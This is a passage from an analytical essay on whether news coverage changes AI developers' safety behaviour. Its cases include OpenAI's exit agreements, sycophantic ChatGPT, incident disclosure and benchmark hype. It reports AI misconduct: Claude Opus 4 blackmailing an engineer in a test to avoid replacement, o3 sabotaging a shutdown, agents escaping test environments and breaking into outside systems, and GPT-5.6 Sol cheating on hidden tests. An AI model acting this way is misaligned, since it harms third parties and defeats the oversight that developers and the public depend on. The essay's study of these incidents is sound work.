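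The reporting very probably caused these changes. The provision had existed since 2019, and OpenAI abandoned it within a week of the first story. OpenAI might eventually have changed the wording without the coverage. The blogger Hasnain quotes a passage from Vox's second story in which Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told employees that the team had noticed the problem about a month earlier. But OpenAI had not changed the wording when Vox published, and a spokesperson told CNBC that the company was "incredibly sorry that we're only changing this language now".

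The leaked documents also weakened the claim that senior executives had been unaware of the terms. Kwon had signed a letter giving a departing employee 60 days to sign a release or lose their equity, and other documents carried Altman's signature. On Saturday, Altman had promised to change the paperwork. By Thursday, after the documents came out, OpenAI had also freed most of the people who had already signed. The second story may have prompted this further step, though OpenAI could have been planning it over those five days.

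Employees also put pressure on OpenAI, but according to Bloomberg they raised concerns after Vox's story, so their pressure doesn't count against the effect of the reporting. This fits Johnson's explanation of why employers improved only in areas with strong unions, though he did not observe workers making demands. OpenAI was also dealing with a dispute over a ChatGPT voice that the actress Scarlett Johansson said resembled hers, which may have made its leaders more eager to end at least one controversy.

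The changes seem to have lasted, but they did not settle every complaint about OpenAI's agreements. In July 2024, whistleblowers asked the US Securities and Exchange Commission to investigate. heise online's *OpenAI* reports their claim that staff needed the company's approval before contacting federal authorities, and gave up legal protections if they did so. OpenAI replied that it had already removed non-disparagement terms from its exit process. This did not address the complaint about contacting the authorities, though the whistleblowers may have been describing older agreements. Republican senator Grassley (2024) wrote to Altman on 1 August that the agreements might be stifling disclosures to regulators.

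Former employees have criticised OpenAI publicly since then. Fortune (2025) reports that Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher, called Altman "a person of low integrity" in a declaration for Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. This is only modest evidence that the release has held, because people can say things in court that a contract might otherwise discourage. Markov had also joined Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors.

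The exit agreements were unusually easy to change through publicity. The terms were in writing, so OpenAI could not deny them once the documents leaked. Hardly anyone would defend threatening people's earnings, and the threat angered employees whom the company needed. OpenAI also lost little by giving it up, especially if it had never carried it out. The change made former employees freer to talk about how OpenAI builds its models, though it didn't directly make any model safer.

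### ChatGPT's flattery and users in crisis

Coverage of ChatGPT in 2025 was about the product itself. In late April, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that made it sycophantic. The model flattered users and agreed with even their foolish or dangerous ideas. Users posted examples over the following weekend, and OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April, three days after finishing the release.

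OpenAI's *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025) describes what went wrong. Some testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company released the update anyway because people in its trials seemed to like it. OpenAI promised to treat such problems as reasons to block future releases. Journalists deserve little credit for the update's withdrawal, since OpenAI's executives could read users' complaints directly. Withdrawing it was also easy, because the previous version still existed.

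OpenAI took longer to act on harm to users in mental crisis. In June 2025 the New York Times described people who had become delusional during long conversations with ChatGPT. In early August, OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-4o had sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependence, and it started encouraging users to take breaks. Later that month, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide after months of conversations with ChatGPT, sued the company. OpenAI admitted the same day that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. It introduced parental controls about a month later.

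The Raine lawsuit explains the parental controls at least as well as the news coverage does. It exposed OpenAI to possible damages and made the conversations public, which gave reporters much of their material. Regulators were also starting to ask questions. The August changes are better evidence of the press's effect because they came before the lawsuit, but OpenAI had its own data on how people used ChatGPT and might have found the problem without reporters.

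It is hard to tell how much safer users became. In October OpenAI reported that an updated version of GPT-5 gave 65% to 80% fewer unsatisfactory responses in several kinds of mental health conversation, but OpenAI designed the tests and decided what counted as satisfactory.

Some public pressure also pushed the other way. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, many users complained that they missed the older model's warmth. Within days, OpenAI gave paying customers access to GPT-4o again, though journalists had spent the summer reporting on its dangers. OpenAI did not retire the model from ChatGPT until February 2026. In the reputation models, users stop using a product when they learn that it harms them, but some of GPT-4o's most attached users wanted to keep the qualities that made it risky for others.

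### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's retreat from its pause pledge counts against the idea that publicity can hold a company to a promise that is hard to keep. The pledge was part of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it will manage dangerous capabilities. A new version, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge, so Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

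Semafor reported that Anthropic had eased its restrictions to avoid slowing down, and Transformer called the change the end of voluntary pauses. Anthropic did not restore its pledge despite the criticism.

The most obvious difference from OpenAI's exit agreements is how much each company stood to lose by giving in to criticism. OpenAI gave up a threat that it said it had never carried out, while a company that pauses alone could lose customers, investors and researchers to its rivals. Critical coverage would have to hurt Anthropic more than that to change its decision. The press also had no secret to expose, because the change was in a policy that Anthropic published. And Anthropic had not clearly broken an accepted norm, because people who care about AI safety disagree about whether it helps for one careful company to stop while others continue.

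Fear of criticism may still have led Anthropic to keep the pledge longer than it wanted, or to offer something in return. The new policy relies on published safety plans and risk reports, which give outsiders more to examine. But outsiders cannot know whether Anthropic would have written the policy differently if it had expected no coverage.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. According to Reuters' account of the story, the model had sometimes done things in internal tests that OpenAI had not authorised.

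This decision was much more expensive than rewriting an exit agreement, and it concerned the kind of behaviour that people worried about catastrophic risk most want companies to take seriously. But OpenAI made the decision before the newspaper reported it, so the report could not have caused it. Anyone who counted safety decisions that appeared in the news would wrongly credit the press for this one.

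Journalists had reported over the summer on intrusions by OpenAI's agents into outside computer systems, and this coverage could have contributed. Another incident after those stories would have done more damage to the company's reputation and might have made regulation more likely. But the intrusions would have given OpenAI's managers good reason to distrust a model that exceeded its permissions even if no newspaper had written about them. Records of the company's discussions might show which concern mattered more.

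The report could still change how long rivals test their own models, since they have learned that OpenAI's next one will be late. OpenAI's employees and customers also now know why the company held back GPT-6.1 Astra, so if it releases the model later, they can ask whether it fixed the problem.

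## Whether bad press punishes the developers that disclose most

OpenAI's managers knew how GPT-6.1 Astra had behaved in tests before any reporter did. AI developers usually know first, because they run most of the tests and keep the records. A company that publishes what it finds gives reporters material for a damaging story that it might have avoided by publishing nothing. Critical coverage could therefore make companies more secretive without making them any safer.

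### Punishing conduct and punishing honesty

The argument is that reporters cannot watch a company's internal tests, so they rely heavily on documents that developers write about themselves, such as incident reports and system cards, which describe a model's tests. A company that describes its failures in detail should therefore get worse headlines than one that had the same failures and wrote less about them. Companies notice this and disclose less.

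Few people would dispute that reporters depend on these documents. But candid companies won't necessarily get the worst headlines if reporters learn about secretive ones in other ways, or treat concealment itself as a scandal. And a company might keep disclosing despite bad headlines, perhaps because its staff or customers expect it to.

The penalty for unsafe conduct is what a company loses because it did something dangerous. The penalty for admitting it is the extra loss from telling the public instead of keeping quiet. Suppose a fault costs a company 10 if it owns up, but 20 if someone else exposes it, because the company then looks dishonest as well. If the chance of exposure is 20%, keeping quiet costs 4 on average, so honesty costs an extra 6. In general, silence is cheaper when

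pH < D,

where p is the chance of exposure, H is the loss if someone else exposes the fault, and D is the loss if the company discloses it. With these numbers, honesty stops being the more expensive choice once the chance of exposure reaches 50%.

Secrecy also weakens the incentive to be safe. A company that plans to keep quiet expects to lose 4 from the fault rather than 10, so it will spend less on preventing it. The reputation model of Correia da Fonseca and colleagues omits this effect because it assumes that good media judge open and secretive developers with equal accuracy.

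If bad press falls mainly on faults that companies found themselves, they can avoid it by testing less. Raising the chance of exposure does not prevent this, because nobody can leak the results of a test that a company never ran.

### The blackmail headlines

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with a 120-page system card. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) describes a test in which researchers told the model that it was an assistant at a fictional company. They gave it emails implying that a new AI system would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. They also told it to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. The model threatened to reveal the affair in 84% of runs even when the emails described the replacement as more capable and as sharing its values, and more often when they implied that the values differed.

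The researchers had designed the scenario so that the model could only blackmail the engineer or accept its replacement. When it had other options, it strongly preferred milder ones, such as emailing pleas to decision-makers. Anthropic found that extreme actions like blackmail were rare and hard to elicit in the final model, though more common than in earlier models.

The headlines left out most of this. Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025) was accurate but did not mention that this happened in a test. Ynetnews' *Claude Opus 4 AI tried to blackmail its creators* replaced the test's fictional engineer with the model's real creators. The headline of PC Gamer's *Anthropic says its Claude AI will resort to blackmail* combined the 84% figure with a finding by Apollo Research, an outside group, that Claude "engages in strategic deception more than any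 other frontier model" it had studied. Apollo had tested an early version and advised Anthropic not to deploy it. Anthropic blamed most of the problem on that version's readiness to obey harmful instructions, which it said it had since largely fixed. However, it had no results from the same tests on the final model, so readers had to take its word that the finding no longer applied.

The articles were more careful than their headlines. Axios mentioned the fictional emails, Ynetnews mentioned the fictional company, and Fortune (2025) explained at the top of its story that the test was fictional. People who saw only the headlines on social media would have missed these details.

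Goldman (2025), in *When an AI model misbehaves, the public deserves to know*, praised Anthropic's openness and described the backlash. Many complaints concerned a result in which the model alerted the authorities to unethical behaviour by its users. Some people said the findings made them distrust both the model and Anthropic. Goldman feared that other companies would respond by revealing less.

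Anthropic had drawn attention to itself for a problem that other companies shared. In June 2025 it published similar tests of 16 models from several developers, and found that models from all of them sometimes resorted to blackmail or other misconduct. The other developers had avoided the May headlines because nobody had yet published such results about their models.

But Anthropic did not become more secretive, contrary to what the candour argument predicts. It ran the June tests after the backlash. In its card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 that September, it again examined the model's behaviour at length and disclosed that the model sometimes recognised it was being tested, which makes good behaviour in tests less reassuring. Anthropic also reissued the Opus 4 card with a public list of corrections, including one that fixed some incorrect test results.

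Other companies were already disclosing less. Goldman notes that Google had published its card for Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks after releasing the model, and that OpenAI had released GPT-4.1 without one, saying the model was not a frontier model. These decisions date from March and April 2025, so the May headlines cannot have caused them. Companies also have reasons for secrecy other than embarrassment. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* records that Anthropic withholds some information to protect its competitive advantages.

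Anthropic may be unusually willing to accept bad headlines because it markets itself as the careful developer. One of its product managers told Goldman that it published its safety standards to put pressure on other laboratories, in what the company calls a "race to the top". The headlines also did not stop the company from growing. Goldman described it as a $60 billion company, and by November 2026 its stock-market listing valued it at about $1.3 trillion. The growth had many causes, but it did not depend on any customers or investors whom the blackmail story drove away.

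### How four companies disclosed their intrusions

The events of 2026 allow a better comparison because several companies had similar incidents within a few months. AI agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google broke into outside computer systems during training or testing. Some had escaped a closed test environment, while others had internet access because someone had set up the test wrongly.

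| Developer and target | When the developer knew | When the public knew | Who revealed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | By 21 July | 16 July (attack), 21 July (OpenAI's role) | Hugging Face, then OpenAI |
| Anthropic: three organisations | 24 July | 30 July | Anthropic |
| Meta: one outside service | Apparently late July | 5 August | The Information, then Meta |
| Google: three companies | Late July | 18 September | The Wall Street Journal, then Google |
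| OpenAI: Australian Medicare portal | By 12 August | Late September | Australia's prime minister |

Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, announced in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous AI system had broken into its computers. The company did not know whose system it was and had reported the attack to law enforcement. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) admitted that its models were responsible. The admission was quick, but investigators were already looking for the culprit, so OpenAI could not count on its role staying secret.

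OpenAI wrote that its security team had discovered the activity. The Indian Express' *‘Unprecedented event’* cites a Reuters report that OpenAI noticed only well after Hugging Face had contained the attack and alerted the FBI. Both accounts could be true if the security team found the activity late.

OpenAI's first statement also left out what data the agents had reached and how long they had had access, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The statement's title presented the two companies as partners in dealing with the incident. In The National's *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?* (2026), the AI researcher Timnit Gebru calls the announcement "a masterclass in branding and marketing" and complains that the press was discussing rogue models instead of what OpenAI had done. If she is right, a company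 can use disclosure to reduce the penalty for its conduct.

This did not satisfy people for long. Fortune (2026) reported that AI executives were demanding more details and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had dodged journalists' questions. Hugging Face's chief executive called for "radical transparency", including the release of the agents' records. On 28 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had also entered accounts on other services. Fortune (2026) pointed out that Hugging Face's full account ran to 23 pages, while OpenAI added seven bullet points to its original post. House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) then wrote to OpenAI with their own questions.

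OpenAI published its technical report on 26 August. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, reported that the company had seen models escaping their test environment in late May and had let the evaluation continue. OpenAI had disclosed this damaging fact itself, as the candour argument would predict. The subheading of *OpenAI details the failures that led to Hugging Face breach* (Washenko, 2026) gave the company a little credit for transparency but added that trust in its people would be better.

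Anthropic's disclosure was the closest to voluntary. The company began checking its records on 23 July because of OpenAI's announcement, found three intrusions by the next day and told the affected organisations on 27 July, according to Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies*. The earliest intrusion had happened in April. Two of the three organisations had not noticed anything, The State of AI reports, so they were unlikely to expose the intrusions themselves. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, urged other laboratories to check their own records.

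The coverage was mixed. An Associated Press story, which PBS published as *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026), explained that Anthropic had found the incidents in its own review of more than 141,000 test runs. The Washington Examiner's headline, *Anthropic’s Claude AI hacks three companies without authorization*, left out that the incidents happened during testing and that Anthropic had disclosed them, though the article's first sentence mentioned the disclosure.

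Anthropic had run these tests with an outside company called Irregular, which also worked for the other three developers. *Meta AI model hacks outside company during security test* (Hamit, 2026) reports that on 4 August OpenAI disclosed an intrusion that occurred during another Irregular test. Meta made a statement about its own incident the next day, after The Information had reported it, according to The Straits Times' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*. *Meta AI model accessed internet, hacked outside firm during testing* (Griffin and Metz) quotes a Meta spokesman who blamed Irregular's misconfiguration and promised a full account later. A similar mistake had affected Anthropic's tests, but Anthropic said it was approaching the fixes as if the responsibility were its own.

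Google kept quiet longer than Irregular's other clients. The Tribune's *Google’s Gemini breaks out of test environment to hack three external firms* reports that Irregular told Google about the intrusions in late July, and that Google made them public only after the Wall Street Journal asked. Google had informed the affected companies and federal authorities, but argued that the public did not need to know because the model had done no damage and had stopped once it identified the systems as real.

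### Whether silence paid

Models from Anthropic and models from Google each broke into three organisations, and both companies had used the same testing firm. Anthropic told the public within a week of finding out, while Google waited about seven weeks, until a newspaper forced it to speak. Both companies got bad headlines for what their models had done, but Google also got one for hiding it. The headline of TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026) went on to say that Google "kept it quiet for months".

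Google may still have gained from waiting. Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies* told readers that the story would probably sound familiar by then. The first company to admit a new kind of failure gets the most attention, so even a company that expects exposure may prefer to be fourth rather than first. Google also made its choice while its rivals' disclosures were in the news, which fits the idea that companies learn from such headlines to keep quiet. But its stated reason, that nobody had suffered harm, would also explain the choice.

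In the Australian case, the delay became the scandal. In June, an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal run by Medicare, the national health insurance system. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026), published in December and based on documents that the government gave to parliament, reports that OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August. OpenAI told the government on 10 September by emailing an address meant for tips from the public, and nobody read the message for almost 36 hours. The news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office.

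Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public later that month and criticised OpenAI's delay. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, flew to Sydney to apologise on 6 October. He said the company had wanted more facts first, but had learned that "it is better to inform, even with partial information". OpenAI promised to tell affected organisations immediately in future. In this case, bad publicity pushed a company towards disclosing sooner, though the government was also considering new laws.

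In all these cases, secrecy failed. If a company hid an intrusion successfully, nobody can count it or compare the company's treatment with Anthropic's. In Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, Kwon agrees that the Medicare breach might never have become known if OpenAI had not sent its email. Two victims of Anthropic's models also noticed nothing. This suggests that exposure can be unlikely, and those are the cases in which companies are most tempted to stay silent.

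Still, disclosure spread after OpenAI's admission, which led Anthropic to search its records. OpenAI found the Australian breaches in a review that followed the Hugging Face attack, and by October it had informed more than 100 organisations of incidents. One company's admission reduces the advantage of staying quiet for the others, because reporters then know what to ask them and can question any contractor they share, and because the next admission is less shocking.

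### Outside testers and inside sources

Outsiders can expose a model's faults even if the company doesn't disclose them. In May 2025, days after OpenAI launched a website for its safety test results, a research group called Palisade announced that OpenAI's o3 model had sabotaged a shutdown mechanism, even when instructed to allow the shutdown. Anyone with access to a released model can run such tests, so a company gains less by leaving bad results out of its own report.

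Outside testers have much less power over unreleased models. One of the models in the Hugging Face attack was an internal prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. OpenAI asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to assess the models' behaviour, and they agreed to publish the terms of their work along with their findings. The terms matter because testers who depend on a company for access can examine only what the company provides.

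Employees can reveal decisions that no test would uncover. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) relays a New York Times report of 29 September that two OpenAI employees had emailed executives to warn that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. According to the report, which was based partly on messages the Times had seen, the executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. Such a story punishes conduct more directly than a headline about a strange test result, because it is about a choice managers made.

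It is also risky for the sources. The Times did not name the two employees, but the executives who received their emails would know who had sent them. In 2024, OpenAI released most former employees from their promises not to criticise it. But the people who know most about current models still work there, and these two did not have permission to speak publicly.

The law gives such people limited protection. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, protects employees who work on serious safety risks if they report dangers to the authorities or to certain people inside the company. It does not protect them if they tell a reporter. The European Union's whistleblower directive can also protect someone who goes public after official reports have led to no action or when there is an imminent danger to the public.

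Companies can respond to leaks by letting fewer employees see test results. That would make embarrassing stories rarer, but it would also leave fewer people able to notice a danger and speak up about it.

### Making companies report

A legal duty to report incidents would take the decision to disclose them away from companies. Hiding an intrusion would be an offence, and because every developer would have to report intrusions, doing so would no longer make a company look unusually careless. After the Medicare breach, the Australian government began considering mandatory reporting, and OpenAI told the inquiry that it would welcome the requirement. OpenAI had already suffered the bad publicity, so it had a reason to want its rivals under the same rule.

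A legal duty to report incidents helps only if it covers the incident in question. California's act requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state, usually within 15 days. The definition mainly covers deaths, injuries, catastrophic harm and models that deceive their developers outside a test, so a break-in that hurts nobody may not count. Constantin reports that European rules might not cover the model that OpenAI blamed for the Hugging Face attack. A company must also look for incidents before it can report them. Anthropic did not find an April intrusion until another company's admission prompted it to search in July.

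### What aviation keeps confidential

Aviation deals with the fear of admitting mistakes by letting people report them in confidence. In December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain while approaching Dulles airport near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood an instruction about when they could descend. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly avoided a crash. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

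The American aviation regulator set up a reporting programme the next year. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA took over collecting the reports in 1976. NASA removes names and other identifying details before it adds reports to a public database. The regulator does not use the reports to punish people. If it learns of an unintentional violation in another way, a pilot who reported it to NASA within ten days can usually still avoid a penalty. These protections do not cover crimes or accidents.

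The system brings in reports of near misses that nobody else would have noticed, and other pilots can learn from them before anyone dies. But passengers cannot identify airlines in the database, so they cannot find out which one makes the most mistakes or punish it by flying with another. The reports also don't show how common a mistake is, because people choose whether to send them.

A similar system for AI might have helped in May 2026. When OpenAI saw its models escaping their test environment, it could have warned other developers without admitting the problem publicly, and they might have checked their own tests two months sooner. The system would not have helped with the misconfigured tests, because nobody had noticed them yet.

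Anonymity would be harder to preserve in AI than in aviation. A report from one of thousands of pilots is hard to trace, but only a few companies have models that can break out of a closed test, so experts could often guess which one had written a report. A pilot who admits a mistake is also an individual whose licence is at stake, whereas an AI company that reports one anonymously may be hiding a decision to put speed first from the customers, staff and voters who could object to it.

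Government investigators examine plane crashes and publish reports that name the airline. A comparable rule for AI would let developers report confidentially when their safeguards stopped a model from escaping, but would make the report public if a model broke into someone else's computers. Under that rule, Google could not have waited to disclose until the Wall Street Journal called.

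## Reports that overstate or understate what AI can do

Some AI companies waited weeks to admit that their models had broken into other people's computers, but they announce record test scores on the day they release a model. These announcements are capability claims, which are statements about what an AI system can do. The developer usually makes such claims first. Hype is coverage that states capabilities or prospects more strongly than the evidence allows. Coverage can also understate what AI can do, by dismissing an ability that good evidence supports or by never mentioning it.

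### How each error does harm

Hype can rush AI development because people act on it before anyone has checked it. It can convince the country or company in the lead that it has fallen behind, as the supposed missile gap did to the United States in the late 1950s. Investors may fund whichever company seems to be ahead, which pays for larger models and rewards the company for exaggerating.

Hype also makes later warnings less believable. Suppose newspapers report that a model can design a dangerous virus, but the model had only repeated a textbook. If a model really can design one a few years later, officials who remember the first report will have a reason to ignore warnings about it.

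Reports that understate what AI can do mostly mislead people outside the industry. Developers can test their own models, and their rivals' once those are on sale, but legislators and voters depend much more on what they read. If they think chatbots only repeat text from the internet, they have no reason to demand safeguards against a model that finds security holes in software. Understatement might reduce the pressure to race for a while, but only if developers trusted press reports more than their own tests.

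A widely shared MIT study from 2025 reported that 95% of corporate AI pilots brought no measurable return. In *An Inconvenient Truth About AI*, the Dutch historian Rutger Bregman, relying on an analysis by the podcaster Rob Wiblin, points out that the 95% included the 80% of companies that had never run a pilot. Out of every 100 companies, 20 had run a pilot and 5 had succeeded. The success rate was therefore 25%, which is not impressive but is five times what the headline implied.

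### Whose claims set the coverage

The best-known study of who gets to describe AI in the news dates from 2018, four years before ChatGPT, when Brennen, Howard and Nielsen examined British coverage for the Reuters Institute at Oxford. In *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, Nielsen recalls that nearly 60% of the articles were about an industry product, initiative or announcement. Industry also supplied 33% of the people and organisations that reporters used as sources, almost twice the share from universities.

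Those figures show who prompted the coverage, but not whether reporters believed what they were told, because an article that criticised a product launch would also count towards the 60%. The researchers' closer reading of the coverage is better evidence of hype. They found that it encouraged readers to expect technologies that could solve nearly any problem.

Nielsen thinks later research mostly supports this picture. He cites a review of 30 studies by Saba Rebecca Brause and others, most of which found that news coverage was favourable to AI and treated it as an economic story. Researchers in Canada found few critical voices. He contrasts this work with that of Nirit Weiss-Blatt, an independent researcher who describes an "AI panic" in which journalists play up possible human extinction and neglect present harms. Much of the research he relies on predates the surge in stories about chatbots.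 An early study of British headlines from that period found that they swung between great promises and imminent danger.

In *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) studied the harms that reporters associate with AI. They collected 31,252 English-language articles that outlets in six countries published between January 2022 and October 2024. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to find the articles that described an effect of AI, summarise the negative effects and sort them into seven risk categories. They checked its output against samples of 300 that they had labelled by hand. It scored 0.82 for finding articles about effects and 0.90 for choosing the category, where 1 is perfect.

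About 40% of the articles (12,385) reported at least one negative effect. The table gives the share of those articles that mentioned each of four kinds of risk. An article could mention more than one.

| Country | Economic, social and environmental harm | Malicious use | Discrimination and toxic content | Misinformation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 37.3% | 31.1% | 20.2% | 19.5% |
| United Kingdom | 36.8% | 38.0% | 21.2% | 18.4% |
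| Australia | 34.5% | 38.6% | 20.5% | 21.9% |
| South Africa | 44.6% | 32.5% | 24.2% | 18.9% |
| India | 28.9% | 34.5% | 15.5% | 16.4% |
| Israel | 25.1% | 34.9% | 25.9% | 15.4% |

Among American outlets, those on the right gave the most attention to malicious use of AI, which appeared in 43.1% of their articles about harms. They often worried that companies or the government would use AI against conservatives, while left-leaning outlets worried that it would spread far-right content.

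Hype is hard to find by counting topics, as one of the seven categories, safety failures and limitations, shows. It appeared in about a fifth of the American articles. In left-leaning outlets, this coverage tended to be about AI working badly, for example because users can easily get around a chatbot's guardrails. In right-leaning outlets, it tended to be about how AI might become powerful enough to escape human control. Both kinds of article count toward the same total, even though the first could lead readers to underestimate AI and the second could lead them to overestimate it.

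The sample also leaves out most paywalled articles. Executives and investors pay for much of what they read, so Allaham and colleagues describe the coverage the public sees better than the coverage that reaches the people who fund and run AI companies.

The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes João Magalhães and Rik Smit's analysis of AI coverage in the New York Times, the Dutch newspaper De Volkskrant and Brazil's Folha de S.Paulo between June 2020 and September 2023. All three newspapers presented AI as bound to transform society in unforeseeable ways, and compared it to nuclear weapons or climate change. Magalhães says this challenges the claim that journalists systematically hyped AI. He still thinks they helped the technology companies by giving little space to people who wanted to resist the technology altogether.

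These researchers disagree partly because they measured different things. Brennen and his colleagues counted sources, while most of the studies in Brause's review judged tone. Allaham and colleagues looked only for harms, so their study cannot show how many articles were favourable overall. An article can also be both industry-led and alarming, if it reports a company's announcement that its own model is dangerous. None of this work compared the claims in the articles with the evidence for them, which is necessary to measure hype. Three claims from 2026 show what that comparison involves.

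### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. The same day, the ARC Prize foundation published two scores for the model on its ARC-AGI-3 test, 62.7% and 99.9%.

The test consists of simple turn-based games that come without instructions. A player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then win. To play, a model needs a harness, which is the software that passes it each turn of the game and determines what it can remember. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the foundation used two:

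- The Standard harness is the same for every company's models. The model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write.
- The Provider Adapter harness also uses memory features that the developer built. For Astra, it preserved the model's hidden reasoning from one turn to the next and condensed long sessions so that the model could reuse earlier work.

Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the adapter. The better result also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000. The amount of reasoning that testers allowed also affected Astra's score, but mainly with the Standard harness, where scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%. With the adapter, the score never fell below 96.7%.

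The opening of OpenAI's launch post gave only the 99.9% figure and did not name the harness. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many reports then compared that figure with the 7.8% that an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored with the Standard harness. The Next Web admits its own launch coverage made the same mistake. The fair comparison is 62.7% with 7.8%, an eightfold improvement instead of a nearly thirteenfold one.

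OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), published in July, had already explained why the lower kind of score can mislead. It described a game in which no leading model had got past the first level with the official harness. GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels when its reasoning was retained and long sessions were condensed. Comparing Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8% therefore gave Astra the benefit of settings that Sol had gone without.

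The Next Web's headline goes too far the other way. Both scores came from a harness, since a model cannot play without one, and any developer can use the features in OpenAI's adapter. The 62.7% is better for comparing companies, and so for judging how close the race is. The 99.9% is more useful for deciding what precautions a model needs, because people who want to misuse a model will not turn off its memory.

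Neither score shows that Astra is AGI. ARC Prize declined to make that claim, noting that its games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world. Astra did use fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, but that was with the adapter, and the baseline was the median among people who completed the level. An accurate sentence might read:

Under the conditions ARC Prize uses to compare companies, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of unfamiliar games, up from 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra scored 99.9% when it could use OpenAI's own memory features.

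This is long for a headline, but it can be shortened. Buntz's (2026) launch-day headline, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*, included both results and the reason for the difference.

### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR, one of the groups that later examined the Hugging Face attack, measures how long a software task an AI model can handle. It finds out how long each task would take a skilled person, then estimates the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, called the model's 50% time horizon. A model with a ten-hour horizon completes about half of the tasks that would take a person ten hours. As eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains, this does not mean the model can work for ten hours without stopping.

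In June 2026, METR (2026) published three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol, because the model had cheated more than any other public model METR had tested with the same kind of harness. On one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. On another, it planted code in its interim submissions to find out what the hidden tests would check. The estimate depended on what METR did with those attempts:

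| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | None given |

The largest figure, almost seven working weeks, is the obvious one to hype, and it counts stolen answers as if the model had worked them out. But the smallest figure could be too low, since a model that cheated on a task might have been able to solve it honestly. Discarding the cheating attempts avoids both assumptions, but it left METR with no data on several of the longest tasks, so the upper end of the interval is more than five years of full-time work.

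METR did not consider any of the three a robust measurement. It judged that Sol was not far ahead of the best existing models, based on the long-term trend and on other test results that OpenAI had supplied. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, 11.3 hours would put Sol about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, both made by Anthropic.

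A reporter who chose one number would also have missed the more important news for safety, which was how often the model broke the rules. Transformer put that in its headline. A sentence that covers both would be:

METR could not reliably measure how long a task GPT-5.6 Sol can complete because the model cheated so often. The estimate ranged from about 11 hours to more than 270 hours, depending on how the testers scored the cheating.

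METR's independence was also limited, since OpenAI gave it confidential information and had the right to review the post before publication. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result, but warns the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

### The enzyme system

The third claim is harder to check because it concerns a discovery, which nobody can rerun like a test. On 23 September 2026, Anthropic announced in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* that Claude had made a biological discovery "autonomously". The comparison to CRISPR attracted attention because scientists turned CRISPR, a bacterial defence system, into the standard tool for editing genes.

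Anthropic's scientists asked Claude to search DNA databases for interesting reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. About 950 AI agents spent 21 hours on the search and narrowed about 3,500 candidates to 20. In viruses that infect bacteria, one agent found a long series of repeated DNA sequences beside the gene for an unusual enzyme. Anthropic's scientists then did the laboratory work and named the system ART.

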